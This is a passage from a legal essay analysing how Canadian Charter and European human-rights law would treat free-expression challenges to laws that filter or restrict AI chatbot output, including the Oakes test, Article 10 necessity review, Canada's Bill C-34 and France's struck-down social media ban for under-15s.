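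A reply whose content nobody requested is harder to classify as expression. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about a bad day at work, and it replies that she should leave her husband. She did not ask for that advice, and nobody at the company chose it. If it is enough that an activity "conveys" meaning, the advice is expression because she understands it. But in *Irwin Toy*, the Court reasoned that parking a car normally has no expressive content, though a driver who parked in a reserved space as a protest could show that it did. This example suggests that the advice is not expression, because it depends on the driver's purpose, and it is hard to identify anyone who was trying to tell this woman to leave her husband.

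She may avoid the difficulty by relying on her own right as a listener. The Supreme Court has held that section 2(b) protects listeners as well as speakers, and Canadian courts have applied it to every phase of a communication, from the maker to the receiver. But those cases involved human speakers, and a Canadian government could adopt Manheim and Atik's reply that the right to listen covers only human speech.

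The developer's claim to protection is less certain than the user's. The Centre for Free Expression post predicts that Canadian courts will follow the US Supreme Court and treat a platform's curation of its feed as expression. The post says it is "a harder question" whether composing or tuning a language model is comparable.

### The Clearview ruling

The closest Canadian ruling concerns a different kind of AI. Clearview AI, an American company, sells facial recognition and built its database by using a bot to copy billions of images from the internet. Alberta's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop collecting images of people in Alberta without their consent. Clearview argued that the consent requirement violated its freedom of expression, and in May 2025 Justice Feasby of Alberta's Court of King's Bench agreed in part.

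Feasby had to decide whether section 2(b) covers automated processes. In extracts that Sookman (2025) reproduces, he started from a Supreme Court ruling that protected the possession of expressive material because possession is tied to the development of thought and expression. He reasoned that gathering information can deserve protection for a similar reason, so a bot's scraping may qualify "when it is part of a process that leads to the conveyance of meaning". The law firm McCarthy Tétrault notes that he did not regard scraping as expressive on its own. According to privacylawyer.ca (2025), the commissioner also argued that mass surveillance was a method of expression that should lose protection, but Feasby still found an infringement.

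This reasoning helps AI developers because tuning a model and gathering its training data are also steps in a process that ends with somebody reading something. Clearview's staff did not choose which faces its software would match, and Feasby did not require them to. OpenAI's staff likewise do not choose a particular answer. A government could reply that a match conveys a fact about a real photograph, while a chatbot's answer may not reflect anything that anyone knew or believed. The ruling may also be overturned. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on October 9, 2026, according to the commissioner's case list, OIPC Alberta's *Judicial Reviews* (2021).

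### The European texts

In Europe, Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces it. Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU's institutions, and its member states when they implement EU law. A challenge to the EU's AI Act would therefore rely on Article 11. Charter rights that match Convention rights have the same meaning, so the Strasbourg Court's decisions shape how both articles are interpreted.

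Both provisions expressly protect the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas", so European lawyers don't have to derive the listener's right from case law, as American lawyers do.

*Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990) shows how much this wording covers. The Swiss authorities refused to let a Swiss electronics company use a satellite dish to show Soviet television at a trade fair, because the Soviet Union had not consented. The Strasbourg Court held that the refusal violated Article 10, which applies to the means of transmitting or receiving information as well as to the content. It also held that a company can invoke Article 10, even though this one only wanted to receive other people's broadcasts.

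A user may also be able to challenge an order addressed to somebody else. After a Turkish court blocked all of YouTube to prevent access to ten pages, law professors who used the site complained, and the Strasbourg Court accepted them as victims of a violation in *Cengiz v. Turkey* (2015). The year before, it had rejected a complaint from a user of two blocked music sites, who could find music elsewhere. By the same logic, a user who lost access to one chatbot might fail, but would have a better case if the government had ordered every provider to refuse the same questions.

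European courts have said little about software-generated text. In *Speech without a Speaker*, Bassini (2025) found a few national rulings on autocomplete, the search engine feature that predicts the rest of a query. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated Google's suggestions as the company's own content and accepted that they could carry meaning, but did not decide whether the constitution protected them. The same year, France's Court of Cassation declined to give a company free-speech rights in an autocomplete case, reading Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights as a right of individuals. That reading is hard to reconcile with *Autronic*, in which the European Court of Human Rights applied Article 10 to a company.

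Bassini suggests that EU liability law helps explain the silence. Since the early 2000s, it has shielded online services from liability for other people's content on the assumption that the services play a passive, technical role. A company that wanted this protection had little reason to claim it was expressing itself. AI developers do not fit this model well because their systems produce new content.

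### The Council of Europe's guidance

The most direct official treatment is the Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026), which went to its Committee of Ministers in March. It describes as "still debated" whether expression made with generative AI should receive the same protection as human expression, and suggests considering four things:

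- whether a person directed the expression, or the system acted partly or wholly on its own
- how the developers designed the system at each stage, and why
- the substance of what a human being is conveying, given that the output draws on the prompt and on earlier expression
- how closely the output reflects the user's original intent

An image that follows a detailed prompt meets these criteria well. The advice to leave a husband meets them poorly, because it doesn't reflect anything the woman meant to express. An AI agent that posts comments without instructions would do even worse. A court that used the criteria to decide coverage would have to make the case-by-case inquiries that Volokh and colleagues warned about.

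According to a note to the criteria, they are not meant to support any "quasi-human right" for AI-generated content. They rest on the assumption that Article 10 should protect everything a human being expresses, directly or through an AI product. They therefore fit the speaker's right much better than the listener's. The professors in *Cengiz*, for example, did not have to show that the YouTube videos reflected their own intentions.

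Elsewhere the Council of Europe does consider recipients of AI outputs. It warns that biased training data can damage their right to receive information, and that filters can in the worst case amount to censorship if companies do not design them proportionately.

### Scholars for and against coverage

Most European scholars doubt that an AI system can be a speaker, but many of them still favor protecting its output. Katja de Vries, whose work Bassini discusses, argues that the word "everyone" in Article 10 refers to human beings. The Strasbourg Court has extended the word to companies, but only a victim of a violation can bring a case, and she does not think a machine can be a victim. She proposes protecting AI output through the right to receive information instead.

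Bassini agrees. He shares Lessig's doubt that a model's output can be attributed to its programmers, and he bases his argument for coverage on distrust of government, as Branum does. He accepts that states may still forbid defamatory outputs or ban chatbots from school exams if they can justify the restriction.

*LLMs as media technology* instead proposes that courts treat language models as part of the media because newsrooms increasingly use them to produce and distribute news. This would help a newspaper that drafts articles with a model more than a teenager talking to a companion chatbot, though the European Court of Human Rights has sometimes extended the right to receive information to entertainment.

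In Europe the listener's right can also support a restriction. The Strasbourg Court expects states to secure media pluralism, and in 1979 it referred to the public's right to be "properly informed". Bassini notes that the word "properly" disappeared from later cases, and whether people have a general right to accurate information remains unsettled. If they do, a government could argue that a filter against false medical answers serves Article 10, while users who wanted those answers could invoke the same article to challenge the filter.

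### Why coverage decides less

The European threshold for protected expression is low, as a complaint by two founders of the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay shows. Swedish courts had convicted them of helping users infringe copyright. According to ApTI's *Legislative and Jurisprudential Guidelines for Internet Freedom*, the Strasbourg Court accepted that Article 10 covers the sharing of copyrighted files, even for profit. The Court then rejected the complaint as manifestly ill-founded because the Swedish courts had properly weighed copyright against the founders' rights. Article 17 of the Convention, however, denies protection to people who use its rights to destroy the rights of others, and the Court has applied it to Holocaust denial.

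American judges have more reason than Canadian or European judges to be strict about what counts as protected speech. Once the First Amendment covers speech, a law that restricts it based on content usually faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. A Canadian or European judge can accept that a chatbot's reply is expression and still uphold a legally required filter, after deciding that the reply is worth less than a newspaper article or a political speech.

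In *Resetting the Foundations*, the Canadian law professor Cameron (2022) criticizes this approach. She finds that judges usually give section 2(b) only cursory attention, then use the supposedly low value of the expression to relax the standard of justification. Limits then rest on judges' statements about value instead of evidence of harm. Her criticism applies especially to AI outputs. A judge who doubts that machine-generated text matters can cover it under section 2(b), call it low in value and ask the government for less evidence, without having to exclude it as Conway provisionally excluded it from the First Amendment.

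No Canadian or European apex court has decided whether a model's output is expression, whose expression it is, or how valuable that expression is. In *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights' proceedings of a January 2025 seminar, Judge Saadet Yüksel noted that the Court had not heard a case directly about AI and human rights, but thought one likely. The Court had still not ruled on generative AI when the Council of Europe issued its guidance in March 2026. In Canada, the Centre for Free Expression had to rely on *Irwin Toy* and another 1980s ruling to assess the status of chatbots in its May 2026 post.

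## How does Canada's Oakes test work?

Section 2(b) of the Charter covers almost any attempt to convey meaning, so Canadian courts would probably decide a challenge to an AI law under section 1. That section permits limits on rights if a law prescribes them and the government shows that they are "demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society". The Supreme Court of Canada set out the test for this justification in R. v. Oakes in 1986.

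### R v Oakes

Police found David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil, worth $150, and $619.45 in cash, according to LawNow. Prosecutors charged him with possessing a narcotic for the purpose of trafficking, which carried a maximum sentence of life in prison. Once they had proved possession, section 8 of the Narcotic Control Act required the court to presume that purpose unless he proved otherwise.

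In *R. v. Oakes* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada considered section 8 of the Narcotic Control Act, which required a person found with a drug to prove that he did not intend to traffic it. This reversed the usual burden of proof and so limited David Oakes's right to be presumed innocent. Chief Justice Brian Dickson accepted that curbing drug trafficking was important enough to justify limiting a right, but he held that it was irrational to infer from a small amount of a drug that its owner intended to sell it. Section 8 therefore failed the rational connection test.

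A legal duty to filter AI outputs can rest on a similar inference. A legislature that requires chatbots to refuse every question about lethal doses treats everyone who asks as a possible poisoner, though many are nurses or novelists. Today, this overbroad inference would probably not defeat the law at the same step. According to the Department of Justice Canada, a presumption now only has to be a logical way of pursuing the law's aim, and judges consider at a later step whether the inference is sound.

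Dickson's version of the test was strict. He required the government to prove its case "on a very high degree of probability" and to impair the right "as little as possible". Later judges kept his steps but made several of them easier to satisfy.

### The steps today

The government still has to justify the limit on the balance of probabilities. How much it has to prove varies from step to step.

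The government must first show that a law prescribes the limit on a right. Customs officers had repeatedly held up book shipments to Little Sisters, a gay and lesbian bookstore in Vancouver. In 2000 the Supreme Court left most of the customs statute in force but found that the officers had violated the store's rights. The government could not justify their conduct under section 1 because no statute authorized it. A written policy can count as law if a statute authorizes it and its rules are binding, general, precise and open to the public, but internal guidelines for officials do not count. A regulator that wants chatbots to refuse certain questions would therefore be safer issuing a binding rule than relying on private advice to its inspectors. A law seldom fails for vagueness, because it only has to provide an intelligible standard.

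The objective must then be pressing and substantial. Governments rarely fail this step, though they cannot invent a new purpose for an old law, as the Court held in *Zundel* (1992) when it struck down a ban on spreading false news. How the objective is defined matters more, because the later steps depend on it. Suppose a government says its aim is to stop chatbots from discussing suicide. That aim only restates the measure, so no milder measure could achieve it. If the aim is instead to reduce suicides among young users, a court can ask whether referring them to a crisis line would help as much as refusing to answer.

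The rational connection step requires a causal link between the measure and its aim, but the government needs to show only that it is reasonable to suppose the measure "may further the goal, not that it will do so". Even so, part of a law failed this step in *Whatcott* (2013), a case about flyers attacking gay people. Saskatchewan's human rights code banned publications that exposed a group to hatred, and also those that ridiculed or belittled it or affronted its dignity. The Court upheld the ban on hatred, accepting that hatred can lead to discrimination. It struck out the words about ridicule and dignity because it saw no rational connection between suppressing that kind of speech and reducing discrimination.

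A law can pass this step even if only some of its applications serve the aim, so over-blocking is mainly a problem at the next step, minimal impairment. Courts now allow the legislature a range of reasonable alternatives there, although Dickson's phrase "as little as possible" suggests that a law fails whenever someone can think of a milder one. They do not make the legislature accept a less effective measure. A milder measure still defeats the law if it would achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner", even if its results would not match the law's exactly.

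Suppose a required filter blocks 98 of every 100 replies that encourage self-harm, along with 10 of every 100 harmless replies on the subject. A narrower filter would block 95 of the harmful replies and 1 of the harmless ones. The government could not dismiss the narrower filter just because it blocks fewer harmful replies. It would have to explain why blocking three more in every 100 matters so much that the narrower filter would not really achieve the aim, which it might be able to do for self-harm.

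The government lost this argument in *Thomson Newspapers* (1998). Parliament had banned publishing new opinion polls during the last three days of federal election campaigns, to keep misleading polls from swaying voters before anyone had time to criticize them. But the ban covered accurate polls too, and the government had not shown why it couldn't require pollsters to publish their methods instead. That requirement, like a label on an AI-generated image, would have helped people judge the material without withholding it from them.

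A legislature whose law fails here can pass a new one. After the Court struck down a federal tobacco advertising law in 1995, Parliament passed another, which the Court upheld in 2007.

Final balancing is the only step that takes full account of how badly a law affects people, because the earlier steps start from the law's purpose. It has rarely decided a case. As of July 2023, the Justice Department could name only one law that had passed every earlier step in the Supreme Court and failed this one, in *R. v. K.R.J.* (2016), which was not a free expression case. Parliament had widened the restrictions that judges could place on sex offenders, including people who had committed their crimes before the change. The Court refused to let a wider ban on contact with children apply retrospectively, but it allowed the retrospective use of a ban on going online, partly because Parliament was responding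 to serious harms from fast-changing technology. A government defending an AI law would want to cite the ruling on the online ban.

If a challenge to an AI law in Canada succeeds, it will therefore probably do so at the minimal impairment stage. The prospects differ for a challenge to an official's decision under the law, such as an order that one company tighten its filter. Since *Doré* (2012), courts have asked whether such decisions reflect a proportionate balance between the Charter's protections and the law's objectives. The Supreme Court describes this review as robust, but a decision survives if it falls within a range of acceptable outcomes.

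Even a law that fails the Oakes test can remain in force. Section 33 of the Charter lets a legislature declare that a law will operate despite section 2(b), for renewable periods of up to five years. Quebec did this in 1988, after the Court struck down its rule that outdoor signs be in French only.

### When the evidence is inconclusive

Because a limit must be "demonstrably justified", courts require scientific or social science evidence when it is available. When research is inconclusive or impossible, courts may accept an argument from reason and logic instead. The government must then show a "reasoned apprehension of harm", which means it has good grounds to expect a harm that it cannot measure.

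The Court relied on this kind of reasoning in *Bryan* (2007). Paul Bryan had posted early results from Atlantic Canada online during the 2000 federal election, while people farther west were still voting. The Court voted five to four to uphold the law he had broken, although nobody could show precisely how early results affect later voters. It accepted that some evidence, including opinion polls, could suffice if logic supported it. The restriction was also much milder than the one in *Thomson Newspapers*, since it delayed the results only by hours, until voting ended.

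For AI laws, much may depend on whether the government could have developed the evidence. A ministry can test a filter by sending a model thousands of prompts and counting the wrong refusals. It can't easily test whether conversations with a chatbot make teenagers more likely to harm themselves, because no ethical experiment would expose them to that risk. A court would have good reason to insist on measurements of the filter's errors but accept logic about the risk to teenagers.

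Judges also defer more to the legislature when experts disagree, when a law protects a vulnerable group, or when a complex law addresses a difficult social problem. A law to protect children from companion chatbots could qualify on all three grounds. Judges generally defer less in criminal cases, where the state is what the Court in *Irwin Toy* called the "singular antagonist" of the person whose right it limits. A regulatory duty on AI companies would therefore probably face less strict review than a law that sent users to prison for their prompts.

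### Expression far from the core

Canadian courts relax the test further for expression that they consider less valuable. Jamie Cameron, a law professor who criticizes this practice, traces its history in *Freedom Of Expression and the Charter* (Centre for Free Expression, 2022). The Supreme Court held in *Irwin Toy* that the state may not exclude expression from section 2(b) because of its content. Later in 1989, in a case about newspaper reports of court proceedings, Justice Bertha Wilson proposed a "contextual approach" to justification. She thought that an abstract ideal such as freedom of the press would nearly always outweigh a concrete interest such as one family's privacy. She argued that judges should instead compare what was at stake on each side in the case, and recognize that some expression deserves more protection.

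The Court adopted her proposal a year later in *Keegstra* (1990), when it upheld the criminal ban on hate propaganda by four to three. Dickson concluded that hate propaganda was easier to restrict because it did little to serve the purposes of section 2(b), which are truth, democracy and personal fulfillment. Courts have since applied similar reasoning to obscenity and defamation.

Cameron (2012), in *A Reflection on Section 2(b)’s Quixotic Journey, 1982-2012*, argues that the Court began to rank expression by value because it was uneasy about striking down laws when the evidence of harm was inconclusive. By her rough count, free-expression claims failed in at least 45 Supreme Court cases and succeeded in about 25. The count doesn't prove that this contextual approach was responsible, and she says it is unclear whether claims under other Charter rights do any better. Her stronger evidence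 is that the approach seems to reduce protection but not increase it. If low-value expression gets less protection, political expression should get more, yet the Court also upheld limits on election spending and, in *Bryan*, on reporting election results.

The best defense of the contextual approach rests on the breadth of section 2(b). If the noise of a club's loudspeaker is protected expression, judges who applied Dickson's original test to every case would strike down many ordinary laws. They could avoid this by narrowing section 2(b), as Conway did provisionally with the First Amendment, but then the government would not have to justify the restriction at all. The contextual approach, which ranks expression at the justification stage, at least requires the government to give reasons.

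However, a court can accept only part of Wilson's proposal and compare the concrete interests at stake without deciding how valuable the expression is. Hutchison, in *Freedom of Expression*, proposes such a test, which would weigh the severity of the restriction against the harm it prevents. The ban in *Keegstra* would still stand under that test, but the justification would be what hate propaganda does to people. Hutchison admits that judges can also disagree about harm. Cameron (2023), in *Renewing Freedom of Expression, Part Two*, would likewise drop the contextual approach and give final balancing a more important role.

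Critics of ranking expression by its value can also point to filters. A judge who ranks expression normally considers what the law targets, such as instructions for self-harm, and places it far from the core. But a filter also blocks some other material, perhaps answers to a student asking about Ophelia's death in *Hamlet* or a mother asking about her son. The low value of the instructions does not justify giving less weight to the loss of those answers.

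### Charter Statements and Bill C-34

Canada's justice minister must prepare and publish a Charter Statement for every government bill, identifying the Charter rights that the bill may limit and the possible justifications. The statement informs Parliament and the public but is not a legal opinion, and a court can reject its reasoning.

Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-63* (2024) is the statement for an earlier online harms bill that never became law. The bill would have required social media companies to block certain content, including intimate images, real or deepfake, shared without consent. The statement places such images "far from the core" of free expression before describing the aim of the duty. It then lists features that limit the burden: companies would not have to search for the images or monitor private messages, and users could contest a removal.

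The statement's reasoning resembles the method Cameron describes. It calls degrading expression "harmful in and of itself", which makes evidence of harm seem unnecessary. But it also describes damage to the privacy, mental health and dignity of the people in the images, and that argument does not depend on anyone's view of the images' value. The bill also required labels on harmful content spread by bots. The statement defends this requirement as modest because companies would only have to give users factual information.

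The government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's Bill C-34* describes it as a framework for social media, AI chatbots and websites. The bill's stated purposes include promoting safety, protecting children's physical and mental health, and reducing exposure to harmful content while respecting free expression. Under the Oakes test, "safety" is probably too general an objective to help a court much, but the court can measure the bill against the more specific objective of protecting children's health.

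Four months later, on October 9, the law professor Geist (2026) complained in *The Missing Charter Statement* that the bill still had no Charter Statement. The minister tabled one on October 19. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression among the main rights the bill engages, along with liberty, equality, protection from unreasonable searches and the rights of people charged with offences.

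Much of the public argument has been about the bill's ban on social media for children under 16. paNOW's *Social media ban for under-16s consistent with Charter, government says* (2026) quotes the statement's defense of the ban. The statement acknowledges that the ban would affect what users can post and read, but cites existing age limits on voting and driving and "considerable" evidence of risks to young people. Children could still browse sites without an account, and a new regulator could exempt platforms with adequate safeguards.

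Geist (2026), in *Making the Case Against Its Own Bill*, replies that the statement cites no studies, case law or foreign experience. He adds that most of it, apart from its analysis of the ban and age-checking systems, repeats the statement for Bill C-63. The government can still present studies in court, so their absence from the statement need not defeat its case. But in its guide to section 1, the Justice Department advises officials to gather their evidence while developing a policy.

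His other objection concerns minimal impairment. He argues that by exempting platforms with good enough safeguards, the government has conceded that something milder than a ban would work. The government could answer that the exemption is the milder measure, because it confines the ban to platforms without such safeguards. That answer depends on whether platforms can get the exemption when the ban starts, and Geist says the ban would take effect before the regulator had set the criteria for one. Canadian courts may also consider foreign law at this step, and France's Constitutional Council struck down a similar ban in August.

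The government's arguments for Bill C-63 would be harder to apply to a duty to filter a chatbot's replies. Chatbot conversations are usually private, and a filter has to examine a reply before the user sees it. Nobody reports the reply first, and the user cannot object before the filter blocks it. To show restraint, the government would need other evidence, such as tests of how many harmless replies the filter blocks.

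On December 2 the culture minister, Marc Miller, said he was willing to amend Bill C-34, although he considers its protections for free expression sufficient, according to Noovo Info's *Ottawa pourrait finalement modifier le projet de loi sur la sécurité numérique* (2026).

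## How do European courts decide whether a restriction is necessary?

European judges ask most of the questions in the Oakes test, but some courts overrule legislatures more readily than others. A French law on chatbots could come before France's Constitutional Council, which can strike it down. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg could later find that the same law violates Article 10 of the European Convention, normally only after the French courts have ruled. Challenges to EU legislation such as the AI Act go to the EU's courts in Luxembourg, which apply the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

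### The Article 10(2) test

Article 10(2) permits a state to restrict expression only if the restriction is prescribed by law, pursues one of the aims listed in the article and is "necessary in a democratic society".

The Strasbourg Court explained the first condition in *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979). English courts had barred the newspaper from publishing an article on how a company tested and sold thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, because families were still suing the company. The Strasbourg Court held that people must be able to find the law and reasonably foresee its consequences for them. The judge-made rules on contempt of court met that standard, but the newspaper won by eleven votes to nine because the ban was not necessary. A statute that required developers to prevent "harmful" answers without defining them might fail the foreseeability requirement.

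The permitted aims include national security, public safety, preventing crime, protecting health or morals, and protecting the reputation or rights of others. States seldom fail to show that a restriction pursues one of these aims. But accuracy is not on the list, so a government that wanted to stop chatbots from repeating false medical claims would have to argue that it was protecting health.

Most cases depend on necessity. The leading case, *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), concerned *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish reference book for schoolchildren that included a section on sex. London police seized copies in 1971, and a court fined the English publisher £50 and ordered the books destroyed. The Strasbourg Court held that a restriction can be "necessary" without being "indispensable", but it must be more than "useful" or "desirable" and must meet a "pressing social need".

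The publisher still lost, even though the book circulated freely in most of Western Europe. The Court reasoned that European countries had no common view of morals and that British authorities were better placed than international judges to decide what British children should read. It called this discretion the margin of appreciation, but said it would still supervise how states used it.

The Court gives states a wider margin on some subjects than on others. In *Sunday Times* it allowed less room than in *Handyside* because European countries agreed much more about protecting the authority of the courts than about morals. It has since allowed very little room for restrictions on political speech, and more for restrictions on commercial advertising. A law that stopped chatbots from criticizing the government would therefore face much stricter review than one that stopped them from having sexual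 conversations with children.

The Strasbourg Court usually considers together whether the state's reasons were "relevant and sufficient" and whether the restriction was proportionate to its aim, rather than working through suitability, necessity and balancing in order. A milder alternative counts against the state, but the state does not automatically lose because one exists.

### Reviewing a general rule

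A duty to filter AI outputs would apply to millions of conversations that no official had examined. The Strasbourg Court considered how to review general rules of this kind in *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013). A campaign group wanted to broadcast an advertisement that showed a girl chained in an animal's cage, then a chimpanzee in the same position. British law banned all paid political advertising on television and radio to stop wealthy groups from buying influence over public debate. The group was not wealthy, and nobody suggested that its advertisement would distort that debate.

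The Court upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. It held that a state may adopt a general rule even if it produces hard individual cases. The Court said judges should look mainly at the reasons for the general rule, and that the more convincing those reasons are, the less the rule's effect in one case matters. It gave great weight to how carefully Parliament and the British courts had examined the ban. The government did not have to prove that a narrower ban would have failed. The group could still advertise in newspapers and online, which also counted in the ban's favour.

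Dissenting judges objected that the Court still had to apply the usual test, however careful a parliament had been. They had a point, since a parliament can debate at length and still pass an unnecessary law. But the ruling gives legislatures a good reason to collect evidence. A parliament that has tested several filters, counted the harmless answers each one blocks and explained why it rejected the narrowest will be in a stronger position in Strasbourg than one that passed the same text in a week.

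### Article 52(1) and the German sequence

In EU law, Article 52(1) of the Charter sets the conditions for limiting any Charter right. The limit must be provided for by law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary. It must also genuinely serve either an objective of general interest recognized by the EU or the protection of other people's rights.

The essence of a right is a core that no public benefit can outweigh, so a court that finds a violation of it doesn't go on to balancing. Such findings are rare. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court of Justice held that legislation giving authorities general access to the content of people's electronic communications violates the essence of the right to private life. A law that gave the police general access to chatbot conversations could face the same objection. But in 2022 the EU's General Court held that a ban on broadcasts by the Russian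 state channel RT left the essence of free expression intact, partly because the ban was temporary and RT could still do research and interviews in the EU. On that reasoning, a filter for one dangerous subject would probably not violate the essence of the right.

If a restriction leaves the essence of a right intact, the Court of Justice asks whether the
restriction is suitable, necessary and not excessive. This test comes from Germany. Prussian courts developed parts of it in the 19th century to control the police, and the Federal Constitutional Court applied it to legislation after the Second World War. In a 1958 case, Bavaria had refused a man permission to open a pharmacy because the existing one served the area well enough. Bavaria feared that too much competition would lead pharmacists to sell drugs carelessly. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule behind the refusal because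 the state could regulate the sale of drugs more directly, without keeping qualified people out of their profession.

The Court of Justice had adopted all three steps by 1990, when it upheld an EU ban on giving certain hormones to livestock. It was lenient in that case, asking only whether the ban was manifestly inappropriate. It is stricter when a law seriously interferes with fundamental rights. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a directive that made telecom companies keep records of everyone's calls and messages, largely because the directive covered people with no connection to any crime. The Court has applied the same steps to the EU's rule on upload filters for copyrighted material, and would apply them to the AI Act's labeling duties.

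### The French ban on social media for under-15s

France's Constitutional Council objected to a similar lack of distinctions in its *Décision n° 2026-911 DC* (2026). The French Parliament had voted on July 21, 2026 to bar children under 15 from social networks. The ban was to apply to new accounts from September 1 and to existing accounts from January 1, 2027. Sixty deputies or sixty senators can refer a newly passed law to the Council before it takes effect, as UK Human Rights Blog's *French Constitutional Council rules that measures to protect minors from social media* (2026) explains. Two groups of left-wing deputies did so, and the Council struck down the ban on August 14.

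The French law imposed a prohibition on the children rather than a duty on the companies. The EU's Digital Services Act sets uniform duties for online platforms, and member states may not add their own. The Conseil d'État, which advises on draft laws, had therefore recommended this wording in its *Avis sur une proposition de loi visant à protéger les mineurs* (2026). Once French law made the children's access illegal, the platforms' existing EU duties to deal with illegal content would apply.

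The ban covered any platform where users could communicate, share content and discover other users and content. The government's written defense, the *Observations du Gouvernement* (2026), listed Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, Snapchat and LinkedIn as the main examples. The ban would have applied to WhatsApp's public channels but not to its private messages. The law exempted online encyclopedias, educational and scientific directories, and platforms for free software or open-source educational projects.

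The Socialist deputies wrote in the PS referral (2026) that they fully shared the aim of the ban on children's access to social networks. The Constitutional Council agreed that protecting children from addiction, isolation, pornography, harassment and fraud could justify limiting that access. It also found that the ban limited children's freedom of expression, which under the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man now includes access to online public communication services. The limit therefore had to be necessary, appropriate and proportionate.

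The government had plenty of evidence that social networks can harm adolescents. It relied on the national health safety agency's review of more than a thousand studies, which found harm to sleep, body image and mental health. It also cited a simulation that linked excessive use to nearly 600,000 additional episodes of depression over the lives of French people born between 1990 and 2012. In January, before the agency's review came out, the Conseil d'État had described the available studies as showing correlations. It thought they justified action, but not a blanket ban.

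The deputies argued that Parliament could have regulated harmful features instead. The government answered that only the EU could impose such a duty on platforms. It said that banning only the worst networks would not work because children would move to others. Besides, every network covered by the ban recommended content or other users, which the government regarded as one of the dangers.

The Constitutional Council nevertheless found the ban too broad. It applied to a network regardless of its features, content or dangers, and even if the network's own protections were adequate. It could cover hobby and self-help communities, some online games, and networks connected with school activities, even though nobody had established that these endangered children. The Council expected the state to show the risk before banning such services, though it did not say they were safe.

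The ban also treated all children under 15 alike. Parents could not lift it, narrow it or permit a particular service, and the law made no allowance for a child's age, maturity or family situation. The Constitutional Council concluded that the ban was not appropriate, necessary and proportionate. It did not say which requirement decided the case, but most of its reasons concern necessity, because they describe children and services the law could have exempted.

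The decision would be more convincing if it had answered the government's main arguments. It does not discuss whether recommendation is dangerous on every network, or whether children would move to the networks left open. Cirhigiri and Witting (2026) point out in *France's Constitutional Council Ruling Tests the Limits of Social Media Bans* that the decision also does not address the argument about EU powers. That argument matters to the necessity test because a milder measure is not a real alternative if a parliament has no power to enact it.

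However, Parliament had a milder option. The Conseil d'État had proposed that the government list the networks that endangered children and ban those outright. Children under 15 could use the others with a parent's permission. The parent would give it through software on the child's device, so that the platforms had no new duty. A Sénat committee had also warned that a complete ban might be unconstitutional.

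It is less clear that parental permission would protect children about as well. The government said that French law already required such permission, because a child cannot make a contract alone, and that this had not prevented the harm. It also cited a survey in which only a third of parents said they monitored their children's online activity. Cirhigiri and Witting, who welcome the decision, concede that companies struggle to verify that the consenting adult is the child's parent, that children can get around the checks, and that separated parents may disagree. The Constitutional Council did not compare the two schemes' results, although a court that applied the German sequence strictly would have done so.

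The ban had another defect, which also affected adults. To exclude children under 15, a network would have to make everyone prove their age. The Constitutional Council held that Parliament had violated the right to privacy by setting no conditions or limits for these checks. The government argued that EU rules already covered them. Cirhigiri and Witting reply that the detailed safeguards appear only in the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, and that France could have written them into its own law. They also doubt that safeguards alone would make checks on the whole population acceptable.

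President Emmanuel Macron responded by asking the EU for a ban (Deccan Chronicle, *Emmanuel Macron Urges EU Ban on Social Media For Under-15s*, 2026). An EU law would normally be reviewed in Luxembourg under Article 52(1) rather than in Paris. France also drafted a new national law that targets about ten features, including endless scrolling and automatic video playback (Journal de l'Economie, *Réseaux sociaux*, 2026). It would let children aged 13 to 15 use social networks with a parent's permission (Euractiv, *La France opte pour des restrictions moins strictes sur les réseaux sociaux*). But by October 30 the Commission had asked Austria to delay its own ban for at least a year while the EU adopted common rules. Loupia (2026), in *Réseaux sociaux interdits aux mineurs*, reported that the request extended to all competing national plans and might affect the French one too.

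### Which reasons would apply to chatbots?

The French law would not have covered an ordinary chatbot, which doesn't let its users find and talk to each other. Suppose Parliament banned children under 15 from all chatbots on the same terms. The ban would cover homework tutors and bank help-desk bots as well as companion apps that play a lover. The state would have to establish a risk from each kind or exempt the harmless ones. It would also have to explain why the ban applied even to developers whose safeguards worked, and why parents could not allow their 14-year-old to practice German with a language tutor. Adults would have to prove their age to use a chatbot, so the privacy objection would apply in full.

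A government would have a better argument at the coverage stage. The Constitutional Council protected access to online services because of their importance for democratic life and for expressing ideas and opinions, and a child who talks to a chatbot in private is not taking part in a public debate. But the child may be looking for information about an election, and could then rely on the right to receive it.

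Parliament could avoid much of the objection that a ban is too broad by banning only companion chatbots, which resemble each other more than social networks do. But it could not simply reuse the evidence about social networks, because harassment, fraud and recruitment by criminals generally come from other users, whom a child alone with a chatbot does not meet. Dependence and isolation are more plausible dangers, and Megan Garcia alleged both in her suit against Character.AI. However, her account is untested and concerns one child, so it does not establish how common these harms are. Parliament would also need evidence about how simulated friends affect teenagers, which studies of endless scrolling do not provide.

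The comparison is weaker still for an output filter, which lets people keep the service and blocks only some of its answers. Age checks would be needed only if children got a stricter filter than adults, and the legislature would then have to regulate those checks. Parents might control some of the settings. The objection to breadth would become an objection to over-blocking. A filter that refused every question about suicide would treat a student's essay as dangerous without evidence, much as the French law treated hobby communities.

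### Alexy's formula and uncertain evidence

The Constitutional Council did not say how much evidence would have been enough. Courts that use Alexy's weight formula have to address that question, because one of its factors is the reliability of the factual premises. He scores it at 1 if the premises are certain, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are not evidently false. These grades correspond to three levels of review that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court distinguished in 1979, in a case about workers' seats on company boards.

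If the interference is certain and the two principles have equal abstract weight, a filter that moderately interferes with expression to prevent a serious harm scores 0.5, 1 or 2, depending on how reliable the evidence is that it prevents the harm. The law fails only if that evidence is weak enough to produce a score of 2.

The same calculation gives different results for milder and harsher measures against a serious harm:

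| Interference with expression | Prevention certain | Prevention plausible | Prevention not evidently false |
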